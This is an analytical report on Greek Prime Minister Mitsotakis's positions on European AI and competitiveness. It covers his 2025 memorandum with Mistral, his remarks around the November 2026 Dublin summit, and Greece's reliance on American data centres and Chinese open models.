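The day before the Budapest discussion, Mitsotakis said that Europe must "secure additional resources" for defence and competitiveness, according to The Press Project's *Mitsotakis in Budapest calls for end to Europe’s geopolitical naivety*. Besides the power lines, he has suggested using the next EU budget to help with housing costs. In October 2026 he said that Greece was one of 16 countries that had pledged to refuse cuts to cohesion policy, which supports the EU's poorer regions, according to News.gr's *Μητσοτάκης από Βρυξέλλες* (2026). If the budget does not grow, protecting those funds will leave less for research and technology.

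In Budapest, Mitsotakis proposed excluding part of defence spending from the EU's fiscal rules, which limit how fast governments can increase spending. He stressed that this needed no additional European money. Greece stood to benefit because it was spending almost 3% of its GDP on defence. By April 2026 he could say that the EU had given governments more room to spend on defence.

Joint borrowing is much more divisive. Before Alden Biesen, Emmanuel Macron called for it to fund investment in areas such as defence and AI, according to To Vima's *EU leaders meet in Belgium to push competitiveness and single market reform*. Germany and the northern countries that traditionally oppose joint debt were against it. Mitsotakis took no side in his arrival statement. His blanket support for Draghi in 2024 implies he was open to it, but he did not press for it at either of the later summits.

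### His priorities and Draghi's

Mitsotakis shares Draghi's complaints about fragmented markets, excessive rules and expensive energy. He has also taken up Draghi's argument that Europe needs more investment, but doesn't say how much. In none of the four statements does he take up Draghi's call to pause the AI Act's high-risk rules, which Draghi made only in September 2025, after the first two statements. Mitsotakis gives housing and supermarket prices much more attention than Draghi does in his case for catching up in technology.

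The larger difference between Mitsotakis and Draghi is in emphasis. Draghi blames Europe's slow productivity growth mainly on its weakness in digital technology. In Budapest, Mitsotakis talked about innovation and start-ups without mentioning digital technology, and he left innovation out of his next two summit statements. He has put cheaper energy first, which would most help industries that use a lot of it, such as steel and chemicals. Apart from data centres, energy-intensive industries are mostly not the ones in which Draghi thinks Europe has fallen behind. Draghi also expected most energy remedies to be slow, so voters may have to wait years for results.

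## Europe's own AI beside the United States and China

Mitsotakis wants Europe to have strong AI companies of its own, but also wants Greece to keep working with American ones and hosting foreign companies' data centres. He has said much more about the United States than about China, which he rarely mentions when he talks about AI.

### Paris, February 2025

Arriving at the AI Action Summit in Paris, an international rather than an EU meeting, Mitsotakis called Greece "a co-shaper of European developments" in AI, according to his office's *Prime Minister Kyriakos Mitsotakis’ Doorstep Statement*. He pointed to an early national strategy, a large pool of scientific talent and Greece's selection as one of seven European countries to host an AI Factory. AI Factories are EU-backed centres that give researchers and firms access to a supercomputer, data and support for building AI. He also cited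 the large data centres that foreign technology companies had set up in Greece.

Most of this shows that Greece takes part in European AI, not that it shapes policy. He gave better evidence of influence when he said Greece had already played a leading role in protecting children's mental health.

The AI Factory exists to help European researchers and firms build AI, whereas a foreign company's data centre serves that company's customers, who may be anywhere, and the company decides who can use it. Mitsotakis listed both the AI Factory and the data centres as Greek strengths without drawing this distinction.

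In May 2026 he told a New Democracy conference that Greece was building a state-of-the-art supercomputer at Lavrio, near Athens, that private companies could also use. Parapolitika published the speech. The supercomputer is presumably the one intended for the AI Factory, in which case it was still under construction fifteen months after Paris.

### The agreement with Mistral

The French company Mistral is Europe's best-known developer of foundation models. On 24 November 2025 it signed a memorandum of understanding with the Greek government, and Mitsotakis discussed it on stage in Athens with Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch. The Greek Prime Minister's Office published Mitsotakis's side of the discussion as *Prime Minister Kyriakos Mitsotakis’ conversation with Arthur Mensch*.

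Mistral agreed to offer placements to up to 30 Greek graduates in science and engineering, and possibly more. Mitsotakis was also interested in its work with public administrations in Europe and Asia. Justice stood out to him as an area where AI could take over routine procedural work and leave judges more time for their decisions. He and Mensch had also discussed software agents at the state employment agency that would match jobseekers with vacancies. He wanted one flagship project within two years that would let him say "Greece did it first".

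He mentioned no price and no promise to favour Mistral's models. Memorandums of this kind usually record intentions without binding either side. He also presented the agreement as part of a policy of working with leading AI companies, and noted that Greece already had education partnerships with other companies.

### His case for European models

Mitsotakis said Mistral had proved that Europe could produce "a global leader" in foundation models. He thought a European company would better understand the European way of life and be more sensitive to the balance between innovation and regulation. Many engineers might also prefer to work for one, if only because they would not have to move to Silicon Valley.

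Mitsotakis was particularly concerned with the Greek language. Models learn from text, and far less text exists in Greek than in English, so a developer may need to make a special effort to capture the language's nuances. He was struck by Mistral's interest in doing so. But American models can also work in Greek, and he did not compare their quality with Mistral's. He was even vaguer about values, and did not describe anything a European model should do differently from an American one.

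Press coverage made his argument sound more like a call for independence. Ta Nea's *Mitsotakis says Europe can build its own powerful AI models* (2025) reported that he argued Europe "must not rely solely on the United States" for foundational AI, and it closed with a quotation in which he calls for "sovereign AI systems". The first phrase is the newspaper's paraphrase, and the official transcript contains neither that warning nor the closing quotation. He may have said something similar that the transcript leaves out, but neither phrase is safe to quote as his.

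Mitsotakis did express a narrower worry about American power, according to the transcript. He did not want large American technology companies to scan Europe for promising start-ups and buy them at once. The founders might do well, he said, but their companies would lose the chance to grow in Europe. His remedies were the 28th regime for start-ups and a Savings and Investments Union, which would make it easier for companies to raise money across Europe.

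### Regulation between two models

In the same conversation, Mitsotakis contrasted the American approach, which he called "extreme deregulation", with a European one of regulating "in a smart way without inhibiting innovation". He rejected complete deregulation but feared Europe might signal to young engineers that they would do better at a big American company. He admitted the right balance was "not obvious".

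Mitsotakis returned to his usual concerns about children and democracy. He feared that people faced with too much unreliable information would end up "believing nothing". He suggested that AI might also help democracy, for example through a "wise" chatbot that could debunk false news. Such a chatbot would help only people who already trusted whoever ran it.

He also said that governments needed to listen to European AI companies when adjusting the rules. These companies know which duties are costly or unclear, but they also gain from lighter ones. Mistral was both a new partner of the Greek state and a company that the AI Act regulates. He did not propose that governments listen equally to people whom AI systems might harm.

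When asked what Europe must do immediately to stay competitive, Mitsotakis answered, "Pass the digital omnibus". The Commission had proposed that package only five days earlier. It is hard to tell how much he was thinking about AI, since he mentioned neither the delay to the AI Act's high-risk rules nor any particular AI rule. He went on to talk about the burden of environmental rules on smaller companies, and complained that the EU had struggled to turn its intentions into results. That complaint hardly fits a proposal five days old, so he was probably urging the EU to get on with simplification in general.

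### What Greece would build itself

Mitsotakis does not expect the Greek state to develop a large model. He told Mensch that the government was building a small team of engineers to adapt existing models, sometimes open-source ones, to specific tasks. He said an early pilot cut the time to review a notary's contract from two hours to ten minutes, with a human making the final legal check.

His comparison was with Singapore, whose government works with outside suppliers but keeps the intellectual property in the solutions it develops. Singapore employs thousands of engineers and pays them well, which he conceded was very difficult for Greece.

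Technological sovereignty is the ability to build or choose key technologies without depending on one foreign supplier or state. A government has a practical form of it when its own engineers can run a downloaded model on its own machines, which makes changing suppliers easier. Without such engineers, it may depend on a contractor even if the model is free.

Greece can also offer AI companies health data in return. Mitsotakis described the data as relatively well organised, covering some 10 million people, and said a company needed to deal with only two ministries to work with it. He did not say on what terms companies could use the data, or whether European companies would get preference. The terms matter because health data is sensitive and access to it could help a non-European company as much as a European one.

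### What officials said before Dublin

By November 2026 the EU's leaders were discussing the subject. Mitsotakis attended two meetings in Dublin on consecutive days. The first, on 12 November, was a summit of the European Political Community, a forum that also includes European countries outside the EU.

Government sources told the Greek press that he would co-chair a panel there on competitiveness, innovation, connectivity and affordable energy. The speakers were to include Ursula von der Leyen and Mark Carney, the prime minister of Canada. *Στο επίκεντρο της ευρωπαϊκής ατζέντας η ανταγωνιστικότητα και η AI* (Κομνηνού, 2026) reports that the sources expected him to present competitiveness as a matter of security as well as prosperity. They also expected him to call for a larger European presence in technology and AI, based on innovation, investment and fewer barriers in the single market,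 and to promote new trade, energy and digital routes and Greece's role as a hub for energy and transport.

That is his officials' forecast of what he would tell the panel. His reported remarks on arrival were more general. Newpost.gr paraphrases him as making affordable energy a priority and arguing that Europe must reduce its dependencies and become more competitive. The article does not connect the dependencies to AI, and he could equally have meant energy or defence.

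### What he said on 13 November

The next day's meeting was an informal European Council. In *Informal meeting of Heads of State or Government of 13 November 2026*, Costa (2026) had invited the leaders to discuss AI. The European Council described this as their first strategic discussion dedicated to AI, according to Xinhua's *EU leaders meet in Dublin to discuss AI, Ukraine peace talks* (2026). Mensch was scheduled to discuss Europe's place in global AI, and Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and AI pioneer, was scheduled to discuss safety, cybersecurity, jobs and the effects on society. Euronews' *EU leaders discuss how to boost Europe's AI industry while tackling risks* (2026) confirms that both took part.

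On arrival, Mitsotakis welcomed the decision to devote "an entire extraordinary European Council" to AI, according to the news site Lykavitos.gr, which quotes him in Greek. The leaders also spent part of the day on Ukraine. Mitsotakis said Greece had for years been at the forefront in developing a national strategy for a technology that could "change everything".

He then said that AI could be valuable for raising productivity in the Greek public sector, and that his "clear goal" was for all civil servants to be familiar with its basic functions within three to four years. He did not explain how the government would measure this. Course attendance would be easy to count but would not show that anyone worked better.

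Mitsotakis also wanted to use AI to make public contracts faster, simpler and more transparent. According to Toumasis, Mitsotakis expected this to save money and planned to put it on the European agenda during Greece's EU presidency, due in the second half of 2027. Software could, for example, flag tenders with a single bidder or unusually high prices. It would still need complete records and officials willing to investigate the tenders it flagged.

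He again warned about jobs and education. According to LiFO, he also mentioned Greece's coming social media ban and said Greece would be the only European country to back such a ban with legal penalties.

Mitsotakis's reported remarks on 13 November were mostly about Greece as a user of AI, whereas the briefing for the previous day's panel stressed Europe's strength as a producer. He is not reported to have mentioned Mistral, European models or competition with the United States and China. This may be partly because he was speaking to Greek reporters a few months before an election. His focus on Greece's use of AI also fits what he told Mensch a year earlier, that public administration and health care were the sectors AI would transform fastest in Greece.

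### What the leaders agreed

The leaders called for more investment and closer cooperation on AI, according to Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026). Costa said Europe needed to adopt AI faster, reduce critical dependencies and attract more public and private money. He also stressed supervision and international cooperation on governing AI. The leaders are due to discuss AI again in February 2027, and its effects on society will be a central theme of the EU's Social Summit that year.

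The leaders adopted no formal conclusions, and the more specific plans came from individuals. Von der Leyen said Europe was planning seven AI gigafactories, very large computing centres for developing advanced models, and expected to mobilise about €30 billion for them. She said Europe's wider technological sovereignty would need at least €500 billion of investment, and promised a financing proposal for the next meeting. Emmanuel Macron announced that he and the Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, would host a gathering of European technology leaders in Paris on 2 December. He wanted European AI companies to find computing power, capital and customers within Europe.

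Costa expected the next EU budget, especially a proposed European Competitiveness Fund, to play a decisive part. This could be awkward for Mitsotakis, who has pledged to resist cuts to cohesion policy.

### Can Europe build strong models?

Mistral's record supports a weaker version of what Mitsotakis told Mensch. In late October 2026 the company released Large 4, a model with a trillion parameters, which are the numbers a model learns in training. The Next Web reported that Mistral also published the values of those numbers, called weights, so anyone with enough computing power can run the model. Few companies can train a model of that size, although size does not guarantee quality.

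His description of Mistral as a global leader is harder to defend. The strongest public models come from the American companies Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra were roughly level at the top of an index that the research group Epoch AI compiles from many tests. Μπαζαίος (2026) writes in *Στο Δουβλίνο οι 27 ηγέτες της ΕΕ* that the United States and China both have a considerable lead in advanced technology, investment and digital infrastructure. Draghi's count of foundation models was earlier evidence of this lead.

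Chinese companies are a more direct threat to Mistral's business, because they make the best models that customers can download and run themselves. Those models trail the American leaders by only months. When Amazon released a downloadable model on 1 December 2026 and promoted it as an American alternative to Chinese ones, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro still scored higher on two coding tests, The Rundown AI reported. A European customer who wants control over a model without paying for the most advanced one can choose between Mistral and several strong Chinese competitors.

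The Greek government could face that choice too. If its engineers look for cheap open models that are easy to adapt, the best candidate may be Chinese. Running it on Greek machines would keep the data in Greece, but the government would still depend on a Chinese company for new versions and would have to check the model for bias and security flaws. Mitsotakis has not said whether he would accept this. At the party conference in May 2026, he said that America was running faster than Europe, and that China was running "much faster in many sectors". He used the comparison to call for urgency but did not set out a policy towards Chinese AI.

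More computing power would help European developers, but the gigafactories are still plans. *EU leaders meet in Dublin for the bloc’s first AI summit* (Stanciuc, 2026) described the project as stalling on the morning of the meeting. Even if the full €30 billion arrives, it comes to a little over €4 billion per site. The centres will also need customers, and developers that can rent computing power but cannot sell their models will go out of business.

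By July 2026, Mitsotakis had become more cautious about European models. His hope that European companies will succeed with applications is more realistic, because they can build on the best available model without paying to train one. But they then depend on its developer for access and prices, and the developer may launch a competing product.

### American data centres on Greek soil

The foreign data centres that Mitsotakis praised in Paris raise the same question of dependence. He did not name their owners, but American companies are prominent among the investors. In 2020, for example, Microsoft announced plans for data centres near Athens.

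Greece has good reasons to want American-owned data centres. They bring investment and construction work, and Greek customers can get faster service and keep their data inside the EU. Refusing them would not create a European alternative, since Greek companies would probably use the same American services from another country. Even a European-owned centre would probably run on chips designed by the American company Nvidia.

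But a server's location does not determine who controls it. American law allows US authorities to demand data that American companies hold abroad, and a company can raise its prices or withdraw a service wherever its servers are. If governments and businesses rely on these centres, moving to a European supplier may also become more expensive.

Mitsotakis is not known to have addressed this tension directly. His policy suggests dealing with it by working with several companies, keeping some expertise inside the government and helping European firms grow. That could reduce dependence on any single supplier, but would do less to reduce dependence on the United States if most suppliers are American.

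He is more demanding in defence. At the party conference he described strategic autonomy as being secure "without depending on others" and said major arms programmes must now have at least 25% Greek added value. He also argued that a first contract from the Greek armed forces makes it easier for a start-up to sell abroad. The government could apply both ideas to AI by giving young companies their first public contracts and asking data-centre investors to reserve some capacity for Greek researchers and start-ups. He has not publicly proposed such a condition for data centres.
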